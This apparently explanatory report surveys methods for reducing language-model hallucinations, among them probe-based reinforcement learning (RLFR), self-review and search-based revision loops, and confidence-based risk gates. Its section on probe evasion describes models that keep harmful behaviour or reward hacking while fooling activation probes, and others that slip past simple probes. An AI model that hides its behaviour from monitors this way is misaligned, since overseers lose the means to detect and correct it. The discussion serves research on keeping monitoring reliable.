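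*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) looked for hidden knowledge in a tiny model trained on arithmetic puzzles. In 490 cases, the model gave a correct equation and then replaced it with a wrong one. The average probe score fell from 0.86 to 0.15, so the activations had changed with the answer and contained no detectable trace of the correct one.

*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of its experiment, offers some guesses about why a model might not use such information. The model may not treat the task as one that calls for facts, since people also ask it for fiction. Post-training may have rewarded it for sounding fluent and confident, or the parts of the network that check a fact may have little influence on the parts that write it.

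### How RLFR works

Prasad and colleagues call their method RLFR, for "reinforcement learning from feature rewards". To train its probes, they collected about 77,000 long answers from Gemma. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted 5 million claims, checked each one twice with web search, and marked 23% as unsupported. Gemma then tried to correct or withdraw the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. The researchers fitted four probes to these labels. Each probe is more complex than the formula above because it has to combine activations from many tokens.

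RLFR then repeats five steps:

1. The model writes a long answer, and a localization probe finds the phrases that make checkable claims.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that each claim is false and flags those at 0.7 or above.
3. In a separate context, the model reconsiders a flagged claim. It chooses to maintain, correct or retract it and writes a short continuation. It does this 32 times per claim.
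4. One of two reward probes grades each attempt, depending on whether it is a correction or a retraction.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model on these grades, much as in GRPO.

Retractions are much easier than corrections because they only have to withdraw the right part of the claim, without supplying the right fact. The untrained model succeeded in 69% of its retractions and 15% of its corrections. Prasad and colleagues therefore multiply retraction scores by 0.65 and adjust them during training to keep about 60% corrections and 40% retractions. The original Gemma also grades the form of each attempt. Vague attempts receive a reward of 0 and unreadable ones −0.2, regardless of the probe's score.

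The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which processes the text that the model in training has written. If f₀ is the frozen copy and f is the model in training, the two possible designs are

reward from the frozen copy = probe(f₀(text))

reward from the model in training = probe(f(text))

In the second design, training could change f so that the same bad correction produces activations with a higher score. With the frozen copy, a given text always gets the same score, so the model can increase its reward only by writing something different. The new text could still be a bad correction that the probe wrongly scores highly.

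Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818, while Gemini would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees. This 90-fold difference excludes the cost of the labels. At the same price of $35 per 1,000 requests, checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten would cost about $35,000, and grading 659,000 attempts would cost about $23,000. With these costs included, a first run is five to six times cheaper than using Gemini throughout, though later runs can reuse the probes.

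### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma for about 360 steps and tested it on 999 held-out prompts from Obeso and colleagues' LongFact++ prompt set. The headline 58% reduction in hallucinations is for the trained model running inside the probing system. For every claim the system flags, the model writes 32 attempts, and the system uses the reward probes to choose one and inserts it into the answer before the model continues.

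The original model wrote 17.5 false claims per answer. Without inserted corrections, the trained model wrote 15.8, a 10% reduction. Inserting corrections lowered the count to 9.6, a further reduction of 35 percentage points. The corrections and retractions also resolved 3.1 of the remaining false claims but wrongly changed or retracted 0.9 true ones, which left 7.4 errors and added the last 12.5 points to the reduction.

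The paper's counts, averaged over three random seeds, allow a fuller comparison. "Errors left" is the number of false claims, minus those successfully corrected or retracted, plus the true claims that the model wrongly changed.

| Model | Corrections inserted? | Attempts per flag | False claims written | Errors left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no monitoring | – | – | 17.5 | 17.5 | – |
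| Original | No | 1 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 6% |
| Original | Yes | 1 | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| RLFR | No | 1 | 15.8 | 12.0 | 31% |
| RLFR | Yes | 1 | 9.7 | 7.6 | 57% |
| RLFR | Yes | 32 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58% |

Training adds about 25 points whether or not the system inserts the corrections. Generating 32 attempts instead of one adds less than 2 points, so most users could skip the extra attempts. Someone who used the trained weights without the probes would get the 10% reduction.

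Even without training, the original model wrote about a quarter fewer false claims when corrections were inserted into its answers, although only 21% of its attempted corrections resolved the claim they addressed. Part of the benefit may therefore come from interrupting the answer with an expression of doubt, whether or not the correction is right. Goodfire also points out that an early correction prevents later claims from building on the error.

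The model said almost as much, with fewer claims marked as false. With corrections inserted, the total number of claims per answer fell from 63.6 to 59.1, but the number not marked as false rose from 46 to nearly 50. Some of the claims not marked as false may be in the corrections.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the data collected for the two reward probes reduced false claims by 39% with corrections inserted, 17 points less than RLFR with one attempt per flag. It did not reduce the number of false claims the model wrote without help. Fine-tuning is a useful control because it uses the same labels, but Prasad and colleagues evaluated only one seed.

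The 58% reduction also counts a retraction as equal to a correction. In the full system, 22% of the correctly flagged claims end up corrected and 36% retracted. In both cases the false statement stays in the text, followed by the correction or retraction. The reduction is 45% when counting only the false claims that the model writes.

After 60 training steps, the model already resolved 53% of correctly flagged claims when the system did not insert corrections, about the same as after 360 steps. But at step 60 it did so almost entirely by retracting claims, and it successfully corrected only 3% of the flagged claims, compared with 17% at the end. The remaining 300 steps mainly taught the model to supply the right fact more often and to make fewer false claims.

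Training also made the model worse at keeping true claims that the probe flagged by mistake. The original model kept 29% to 44% of them, depending on the seed, while the trained model kept almost none. Maintaining a claim earned no positive reward, so the model learned to change whatever the probe flagged. This does limited harm because 85% of the flags are right, but it would do much more with a less precise probe.

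### Labels, judges and side effects

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the data for the probes and judged the final answers using the same prompts, so the evaluation can't reveal mistakes that the probes learned from Gemini. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't report an error rate.

Obeso and colleagues tested their similar labelling system, which used Claude. A human agreed with its labels on 84% of 50 items. In another test, it caught 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. If Gemini wrongly flagged claims that often, it would do so about seven times in each of the original model's answers, as many as the full system's remaining errors. RLFR's false-alarm rate is probably lower, because it counts a claim as false only if two separate checks agree.

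Most general abilities changed little. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and scores on nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less. Gemini chose the trained model's answers over the original's in 50.9% of 999 pairs. But these answers had no inserted corrections, so the comparison doesn't show whether readers would accept the interruptions needed for the 58% result.

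In about 3% of answers with inserted corrections, a mistaken correction disrupted the rest of the answer. When asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model made a valid correction, then retracted its claim that the case existed. It kept discussing the case while repeatedly retracting what it had just said.

### The risk that models learn to evade probes

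Some AI safety researchers call using a model's internals in training "the most forbidden technique". Their main concern is that training on probes may ruin their use as an independent test of the finished model, for instance to detect lying. The model might keep the unwanted behaviour but represent it in a way the probe can't detect.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) argues that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that internals need not be a worse measure than outputs. Training tends to find the solution that is easiest to learn, so a probe can work if fooling it is harder than learning the desired behaviour. A commenter replies that when bad behaviour seems to vanish after training on internals, the obvious possibility is that it has only become hidden. Ruling this out requires a detector that was not used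 in training. The commenter also expects companies to adopt a useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on those who suspect a problem.

Prasad and colleagues offer evidence that evasion doesn't explain their results. The share of single attempts that succeeded rose from 17% to 52%, as graded by Gemini, which played no direct part in the reward. The reward probes also worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. When the probes chose from 32 attempts, about 55% of the chosen ones succeeded in both cases. The detection probes caught 61% of the trained model's false claims, compared with 62% before training.

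This is fairly strong evidence that the corrections really improved. It is weaker evidence about whether a model would learn to hide false claims from a detector, because RLFR rewards what the model writes after the detector flags something and never rewards an answer for avoiding a flag. A harder test would penalise flagged claims directly, then use new probes and human checks to look for hidden false claims.

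Later experiments come closer to this test, though on behaviours other than hallucination. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to lower the scores of probes that read their activations, adjusting the weights directly through the probe's formula. When the probe was fixed, it soon classified the activations as harmless, but the harmful behaviour continued. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, harmful behaviour fell substantially, and a newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* had guessed that repeated updating would be riskier for later monitoring.

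Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire later found, in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, that rewards from a frozen copy produced less harmful models than continuously updated probes, at the same level of usefulness. The frozen copy also left harmfulness easier to monitor. In a separate experiment on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its tests, adjusting the weights through the probe's score reduced the hacking but made the original probe much worse at detecting it. A refitted probe of the same simple kind could detect it again. The frozen-copy result supports RLFR's design, but it comes from Goodfire, the company that developed RLFR.

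A probe's scores can also drift when the model isn't trained against the probe. In *Honesty Is a Race*, some models' behaviour collapsed during ordinary reinforcement learning on solvable and unsolvable problems. A probe fitted before training still separated the two kinds of problem well, with AUCs between about 0.90 and 0.99. In the runs on simpler problems, however, the average score for unsolvable problems had moved to the "solvable" side of the original threshold. A probe used as a monitor therefore needs its threshold recalibrated after training.

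A frozen copy does not protect against text that fools the probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy's arithmetic probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.98, yet using it as the reward lowered the model's accuracy by 25 points, because the model learned stylistic habits that had only accompanied correct answers. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also reports that models easily evaded simple probes as their responses grew longer, while probes that learn which tokens to focus on were harder to evade. RLFR uses the second kind of probe and penalises overly long attempts.

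Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the verdict of an exact answer checker, so that a wrong answer could no longer earn a high reward. RLFR has no equivalent checker for open-ended claims. Its extra judges check that a correction is readable and specific, but only the probe assesses whether it is true. Prasad and colleagues accept that, with further training, fooling the probe might eventually become easier than improving the corrections.

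## Checking and revising a draft before it is sent

RLFR corrects claims while the model is still writing, but leaves the false statement in the text. A system can instead check and rewrite a finished draft before showing the user anything. The basic form of this method requires no training or access to the weights, so anyone who can prompt a model can try it.

The process is a loop:

1. The model drafts an answer.
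2. A checker returns feedback on the draft.
3. If the feedback meets a stopping rule, or the loop has reached its maximum number of rounds, the system sends the current draft.
4. Otherwise, the model rewrites the draft using the feedback, and the loop returns to step 2.

The feedback can come from the model that wrote the draft, from a metric that scores some property of the text, or from outside evidence such as search results. Most disagreement about the loop concerns models that check their own drafts.

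### A model as its own critic

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model to answer, criticise the answer and rewrite it, with a separate prompt and worked examples for each step. Each rewriting prompt includes all the earlier drafts and criticisms, to discourage the model from repeating a mistake. The loop stops after four rounds, or earlier if the criticism indicates that nothing needs changing.

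The method worked well for style. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4's revised dialogue replies beat its first drafts about three times in four. On grade-school maths, however, its accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The feedback was the weak point. ChatGPT got a quarter of the maths problems wrong but reported that everything looked good in 94% of its solutions, so it missed at least three-quarters of its errors. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, accuracy rose by more than 5 percentage points.

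### One date through Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives the model an easier task than judging its own answer. The model generates a question about each fact in its draft, then answers it without access to the draft. For example, if the draft says that the Mexican–American War lasted from 1846 to 1849, rather than 1848, the model could generate the question "When did the Mexican–American War end?" and answer it without the incorrect date in view.

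1. **Draft.** The text contains the false date, 1849.
2. **Plan.** The model reads the draft and writes a question that would test the claim: "When did the Mexican American war start and end?"
3. **Check.** A new prompt contains only this question, and the model answers "1846 to 1848". Another prompt compares that answer with the draft and marks the two as inconsistent.
4. **Revise.** The last prompt contains the draft and the results of the checks, and the model changes 1849 to 1848.

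If the model could see the draft during the check, it might copy 1849. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several versions on biographies written by Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. The last two columns are approximate because they multiply claim precision by the number of facts.

| Version | Claim precision | Facts per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
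| Draft visible during check | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Draft hidden | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Draft hidden, explicit comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The full method removed about half of the unsupported facts and very few supported ones. Hiding the draft added about 3 points of precision, and the explicit comparison added nearly 8. The method removed a larger share of correct answers on questions that asked for lists, such as politicians born in a particular city. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer, but correct names also fell by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

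The process used no outside information, so the model must already have been able to produce the right facts. On the list questions, only about 17% of the names in the drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. The method should therefore work on what Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions. But if the model answers 1849 however the question is worded, the check will confirm that answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises the same concern about specialised fields such as engineering.

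### Scores as feedback

*Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses numerical scores as feedback to a model answering medical questions. The model first writes some background knowledge. If the factuality score for this background is below a threshold, the model is given the score and prompted for a better version. The model then answers from the background, and a second metric scores how well the answer agrees with it. A third metric compares the answer with the question, and if they match poorly, the model starts over.

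The factuality score is the log-probability that a language model assigns to the background text after a prompt asking for factual medical knowledge. The model receives feedback that its text "is not strongly supported by empirical evidence", but the system does not check any evidence.

Human raters found that the share of factually inconsistent sentences fell from 8.06% to 6.33% for ChatGPT and from 8.69% to 7.38% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model. These changes are modest, and the percentages for whole answers imply that the raters saw only about 150 answers from each system. It is also unclear whether the numbers in the feedback matter. Without them, ChatGPT's score on an automatic consistency measure barely changed for whole answers (0.68 to 0.67) but fell from 0.66 to 0.60 for individual sentences.

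*Ask, Assess, and Refine* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses metrics more closely tied to evidence, which check for citation errors and for information that the retrieved evidence doesn't contain. The system turns the results into written instructions for the next revision. Lee and colleagues report improvements in correctness, fluency and citation quality on three sets of questions.

### Searching for evidence: RARR and CRITIC

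*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that researches and revises a draft after a model has written it. The system generates questions about the draft, runs a Google search for each one and selects the most relevant four-sentence passage. It then prompts a language model to check whether the draft and the passage imply the same answer. If they don't, it prompts the model to edit the draft, changing as little as possible. In one example, a draft said that an Indian pay commission submitted its report in 2016. The search results gave the date as 19 November 2015, and RARR changed only the year.

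On passages answering factual questions, RARR raised the share of fully supported sentences from 35.4% to 43.4%, and its revisions preserved the original intent 90% of the time. An earlier editing model reached 48.3% but preserved the intent only 16% of the time, often because it reduced the passage to one sentence. More than half of RARR's sentences still lacked full support, partly because it tends to keep claims it can't find evidence for.

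*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) repeats the cycle for up to three rounds. In each round, the model searches Google, criticises its answer in light of the results and rewrites it. It stops early if the answer stays the same for two corrections in a row. Gou and colleagues also ran the same prompts without the search tool, so that the model had to supply its own evidence. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answer, averaged over three sets of 500 factual questions.

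| Model | First answer | Revised without search | Revised with search | With search, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| ChatGPT | 62.1 | 64.4 | 69.8 | 74.5 |

Without search, revision left the older model's score unchanged and raised ChatGPT's by 2.3 points. With search, it raised the older model's score by 5.6 points and ChatGPT's by 7.7. The last column shows the results when the researchers used the correct answers to decide which drafts to revise. This added more than 4 points, largely because the model could no longer change right answers to wrong ones.

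### When the correct answers decide when to stop

Gou and colleagues labelled that last version an idealised case. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some earlier successes had depended on the same help. Two well-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, checked each answer against the correct one and stopped revising once they matched. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without this check, allowing up to two rounds of revision.

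| Model and test | First answer | Correct answers decide when to stop | Two rounds without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, multi-step facts | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, grade-school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, multi-step facts | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

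If revision stops as soon as an answer matches the correct one, accuracy can't fall, and even random guessing raises it. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the five-option common-sense questions by "correcting" itself this way. Guessing at random among the options not yet rejected would have fixed half of its errors in two tries and raised its accuracy to about 88%.

Without this help, the result depends on how often the model fixes wrong answers and spoils right ones. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

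change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × b

which is positive only if f/b > a/(1 − a). For GPT-4 on maths, *a* is 0.955, so its rate of fixing wrong answers had to be more than 21 times its rate of spoiling right ones. A model that is usually right therefore needs a very reliable critic. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review prompt on two other models, and none raised accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also found that letting several copies of a model debate did no better than a majority vote over the same number of independent answers, so comparisons need to account for the extra computation. They also objected that some first prompts had been needlessly vague. In one *Self-Refine* task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but the instruction to include them all was clear only in the feedback. Revision raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%. When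 they put that instruction in the first prompt, the first draft used 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

Huang and colleagues' criticism is convincing for the experiments it covers, but it doesn't refute Chain-of-Verification. That method asks the model specific factual questions, such as when a war ended, instead of asking whether its answer is right. Removing a false sentence can also be enough to improve a long answer. Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning, and they accept that models can revise the style of their own answers or remove offensive content.

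### What holds for newer models

More recent results show smaller changes in accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) let GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini review their answers up to ten times. Both models' accuracy rose by about 1 point on US medical licensing questions and fell by about 2 points on questions about research abstracts. On a third test, GPT-4o got two fewer of the 244 questions right after review. GPT-4o accepted its first answer more than 85% of the time on every test. It got 29% of the questions about abstracts wrong, so it must have accepted about half of those wrong answers or more.

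Neither of these models is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models already check and revise their work as they go, so the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is out of date as a general description of what models can do in maths. *AhaPro* (2026) still describes unaided self-correction as unreliable, but it bases this on Huang and colleagues' paper, not a new test. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) does include reasoning models. It tests whether another round of revision helps after they have deliberated, and acknowledges that this can't isolate the effect of their reasoning training.

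Better reasoning probably helps less with invented facts than with calculation mistakes. A mistake in a calculation often leads to a contradiction that the model can find by checking its steps, but a wrong birthday usually doesn't contradict anything. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) draws a related distinction between tasks with explicit constraints, which a model can check, and tasks where revision is more like a second opinion. On HalluHard, web search lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate even with reasoning on. For factual errors, checking against outside evidence therefore still has much better support than another round of self-review.

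A model may also fail to act on outside feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without a user's comment on what was wrong. On 1,000 natural examples, the comment raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Even with the comment, the small model left almost half of the problems unresolved. These problems include more than factual errors, and the measure covers only the problem the user raised, so a revision could score well while introducing a different error.

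*Feedback Friction* (2025) describes similar resistance to outside feedback. It rules out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations. Changing how the model sampled its answers helped only modestly, and the paper suggests training models to use feedback better.

### VeriFY: training the habit of checking

VeriFY, from Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trains a model to check itself and abstain when the check fails. The researchers build each training example in five stages:

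1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A larger model writes a probing question, such as a rewording or a question about something the answer implies.
3. The original model answers the probing question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the trivia question again, this time with the probing question and its answer in the prompt.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the trivia question are consistent. If they are, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise it ends with an abstention.

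After fine-tuning on these examples, the model carries out the whole sequence itself before replying.

The wrong answers in the examples create a problem. Fine-tuning normally raises the probability of every word in an example, so one that shows how to catch "1849" would also teach the model to write 1849. VeriFY therefore leaves the wrong answers out of the training loss, a technique called masking:

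loss = −Σ log P(stage | question, earlier stages), summed over stages without a hallucination

The wrong answer stays in the text the model reads, so training can still teach it to question the answer and judge it inconsistent. A stricter version, span masking, excludes everything up to and including the last wrong answer.

These results are for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, on TriviaQA, which also supplied the training questions. "Knowledge probing" trains the model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong. "Self-consistency" samples several answers and abstains if they disagree.

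| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |
| Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 22.9% |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |

VeriFY with span masking replaced many wrong answers with abstentions and lost few correct ones. Self-consistency did nearly as well here without any training, but it lost far more correct answers with some of the smaller models.

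The results only partly support the argument for masking. If training on wrong answers taught the model to repeat them, the unmasked version should make more errors, but it made the fewest in five of the eight models. In those five, it also abstained more and gave fewer correct answers. In the other three, the two Llama models and Gemma-3-12B, span masking reduced errors without losing correct answers.

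Altinisik and colleagues report in their abstract that VeriFY reduces hallucination rates by 9.7% to 53.3% and lowers recall by 0.4% to 5.7%. Recall is the share of questions the model could answer that it still answers. The main TriviaQA results don't match these ranges, perhaps because the abstract also covers other tests. With span masking, wrong answers fell by 34% to 76% in relative terms, and recall was 85.0% to 94.3%, so the models declined roughly 6% to 15% of the questions they could have answered.

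The check also misses errors that a model makes consistently, and Altinisik and colleagues excluded all examples of these errors from VeriFY's training data. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions not used in training, Gemma-2-9B's error rate among answered questions fell only from 56% to 46%. Training on examples from a different model family also did not teach a model when to abstain. Gemma-2-9B abstained on just 1.5% of questions after training on examples from a Qwen model.

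### What revision costs, and what it can break

In Huang and colleagues' setup, one round of revision takes three model calls instead of one, and two rounds take five. The full version of Chain-of-Verification needs a draft, a plan and a rewrite, plus an answer and a comparison for each checking question. With *n* questions and one planning prompt, that makes 2*n* + 3 calls, or 23 for ten questions. Many of these can run at the same time, so the delay grows more slowly than the number of calls, but the user still has to wait for the last stage. RARR and CRITIC add the time and expense of web searches. VeriFY avoids separate calls, but the model has to write out its checks before it replies.

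Later rounds of revision usually bring less benefit. In CRITIC, the first two or three rounds produced most of the improvement. In Self-Refine's code optimization task, the first round raised the score by 5.0 points and the next two together added only 1.8.

Revision can also replace a true statement with a false one. Dhuliawala and colleagues unintentionally give an example. A draft includes the US annexation of Texas in 1845, and the checking question is when Texas seceded from Mexico. The answer is 1836, and both dates are correct because they refer to different events. Dhuliawala and colleagues nevertheless say the comparison should flag an inconsistency, and a model that acted on this flag could introduce an error.

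Outside evidence can also mislead a model. RARR changed a correct statement that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC because it found a page about watching the show on MeTV, a channel that broadcasts reruns. In another case, it correctly changed the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four, but left the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. On yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, the editing systems that Gao and colleagues tested lowered the accuracy of the final answers by up to 2.6 points.

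RARR has two safeguards against unnecessary changes. It edits only when its agreement check finds a conflict, and it rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or half of the original text. Neither helps when the source is wrong. California grows several times as many peaches as South Carolina, and one draft correctly said that California produces the most in the United States. RARR found an article that agreed when it used the sentence itself as the search query. But when it searched with a neutral question about which state produces the most, it found a newer article naming South Carolina and edited the draft to match.

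## Risk gates that withhold doubtful answers

Rewriting a draft can make a true statement false, as RARR did in the peaches example. A risk gate only determines what happens to the draft next and doesn't change its wording, so it can't introduce this kind of error, though it may withhold a true statement.

### Score, threshold and action

A gate computes a risk score for each draft, compares it with a threshold and acts on the result. Kalai and colleagues tried a gate that scores risk by whether two answers disagree and abstains if they do.

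When a draft is doubtful, the system could search for documents and draft again, or pass the draft to a slower checker or a person. Abstaining is often the least helpful response. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) uses a gate to plan the response to a cyberattack. A language model proposes several actions and predicts how long recovery would take after each one. If the predictions differ too much, the system tries the most promising action on a simulated copy of the network and gives the model the result before it proposes again. Recovery times were up to 30% shorter than with frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

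A gate can also use two thresholds, releasing low-risk drafts, blocking high-risk ones and running a stronger check only on those in between.

### Where the score comes from

The score that takes the least compute is the model's own confidence. A developer can ask the model for a percentage. Another method, called P(True), asks the model whether the draft is true and uses the probability it assigns to the answer "True". The average probability of the words in the draft also works to some extent, but it is low whenever a fact can be phrased in many ways.

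Semantic entropy avoids this problem by comparing meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had a model answer each question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. Another model then grouped the answers, putting two together if each implied the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. The score is

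semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

where the sum runs over the groups and P(C) is the probability of group C. The full version computes P(C) from the model's word probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of the ten answers that fall in the group, so it needs only the text, and it performed about as well.

Suppose a model says six times that the Mexican–American War ended in 1848, three times that it ended in 1849 and once that it ended in 1847. The simpler version gives

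−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would score ln 10, or about 2.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate would withhold the draft even if it contained the correct date.

If the model gives the wrong answer, 1849, all ten times, the answers form one group with probability 1, and the score is −1 × ln 1 = 0. This is the lowest possible score, so the answer passes at any threshold.

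Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.790 across five sets of questions and six models, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a simple probe. The probe did even worse on kinds of question it had not seen in training, whereas semantic entropy needs no labelled examples.

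This ranking doesn't hold everywhere. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, found that probes were more consistently strong on factual questions, although semantic entropy was best on two of the three question sets for Qwen2.5 7B. Probes also did better in Obeso and colleagues' experiments with long answers. A probe needs labelled answers only once, for training, and then adds almost no delay, while semantic entropy requires the model to generate extra answers to every question.

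To apply semantic entropy to biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then compared three new answers to each question with the original claim. On 150 claims by GPT-4, the method performed better than P(True) when the gate withheld less than about 20% of the claims, and slightly worse when it withheld more.

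### Errors that come out the same every time

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this limitation in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the original answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. The table shows the range of AUCs across four models and two question sets.

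| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, plus a probe on another model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy is almost true by definition, since errors that never vary have very little entropy. The drop for probes is more informative because it suggests that the model's activations also contain less evidence of these errors.

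Tan and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, all now old. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many that repeated, or slightly more. If this pattern holds for current models, sampling misses a growing share of the remaining errors.

A different model is a better check. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. The method in the last row of the table therefore has a second model read the answer and fits another probe to that model's activations.

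Some of the benefit probably comes from extra knowledge in the second model. For Qwen2.5 7B's repeated errors on science questions, adding Qwen2.5 72B raised the AUC from 0.825 to 0.869, and the best combination gave the 7B model's own probe no weight. But adding Llama 3.2 3B, which is smaller than Qwen2.5 7B, still raised the AUC to 0.845, so different training seems to help too.

Checking a draft against documents can also catch a repeated error, provided the system finds the right documents. The score may simply be the share of the draft's words that are missing from the source, or it may come from an entailment model, a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that small entailment models matched or beat confidence ratings from larger language models while using less than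 a hundredth of the computation.

### The curve of errors against answers

Whichever risk score the gate uses, the developer has to choose how many answers to withhold. Suppose a model gets 35 of 100 questions wrong, and the gate releases its answers from lowest to highest risk.

| Answer rate | Wrong answers released | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 5% |
| 40% | 4 | 10% |
| 60% | 10 | 17% |
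| 80% | 20 | 25% |
| 100% | 35 | 35% |

Plotting the last column (the error rate among answered questions) against the first (the answer rate) gives what the technical literature calls the risk–coverage curve. A gate that withheld answers at random would have an error rate of about 35% at every answer rate. A perfect gate would release no errors until it had released all 65 correct answers.

The area under the curve summarises a gate's performance in one number, and lower is better. Two gates with the same area can still perform differently at the answer rate a product needs, so the area is most useful for a first comparison.

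Zhang and colleagues used these curves to test whether a model needs to learn to abstain. They trained models only to answer correctly, then added a probe as a gate. At the same answer rates as TruthRL, this combination's error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The whole advantage came from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, on which the combination's error rate was 5 points lower. On the other two models, TruthRL's error rate was 0.3 points lower.

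The stronger argument for the gate is that a developer can change the answer rate immediately by moving the threshold. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards from −0.5 to +0.5, the answer rate varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. But training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama, so they had to refit the probe afterwards.

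### What 300 test answers can establish

Each point on the curve is an estimate. Suppose a developer fixes a threshold, tests it on new questions with known answers, and finds 9 errors among the 300 answers that the gate releases. The observed error rate is 3%, but a gate with a true error rate of 5% would release 9 or fewer wrong answers in about one such test in fifteen.

The one-sided 95% upper bound is the true rate u at which so few errors would occur only 5% of the time:

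P(9 or fewer errors in 300, if the true rate is u) = 0.05

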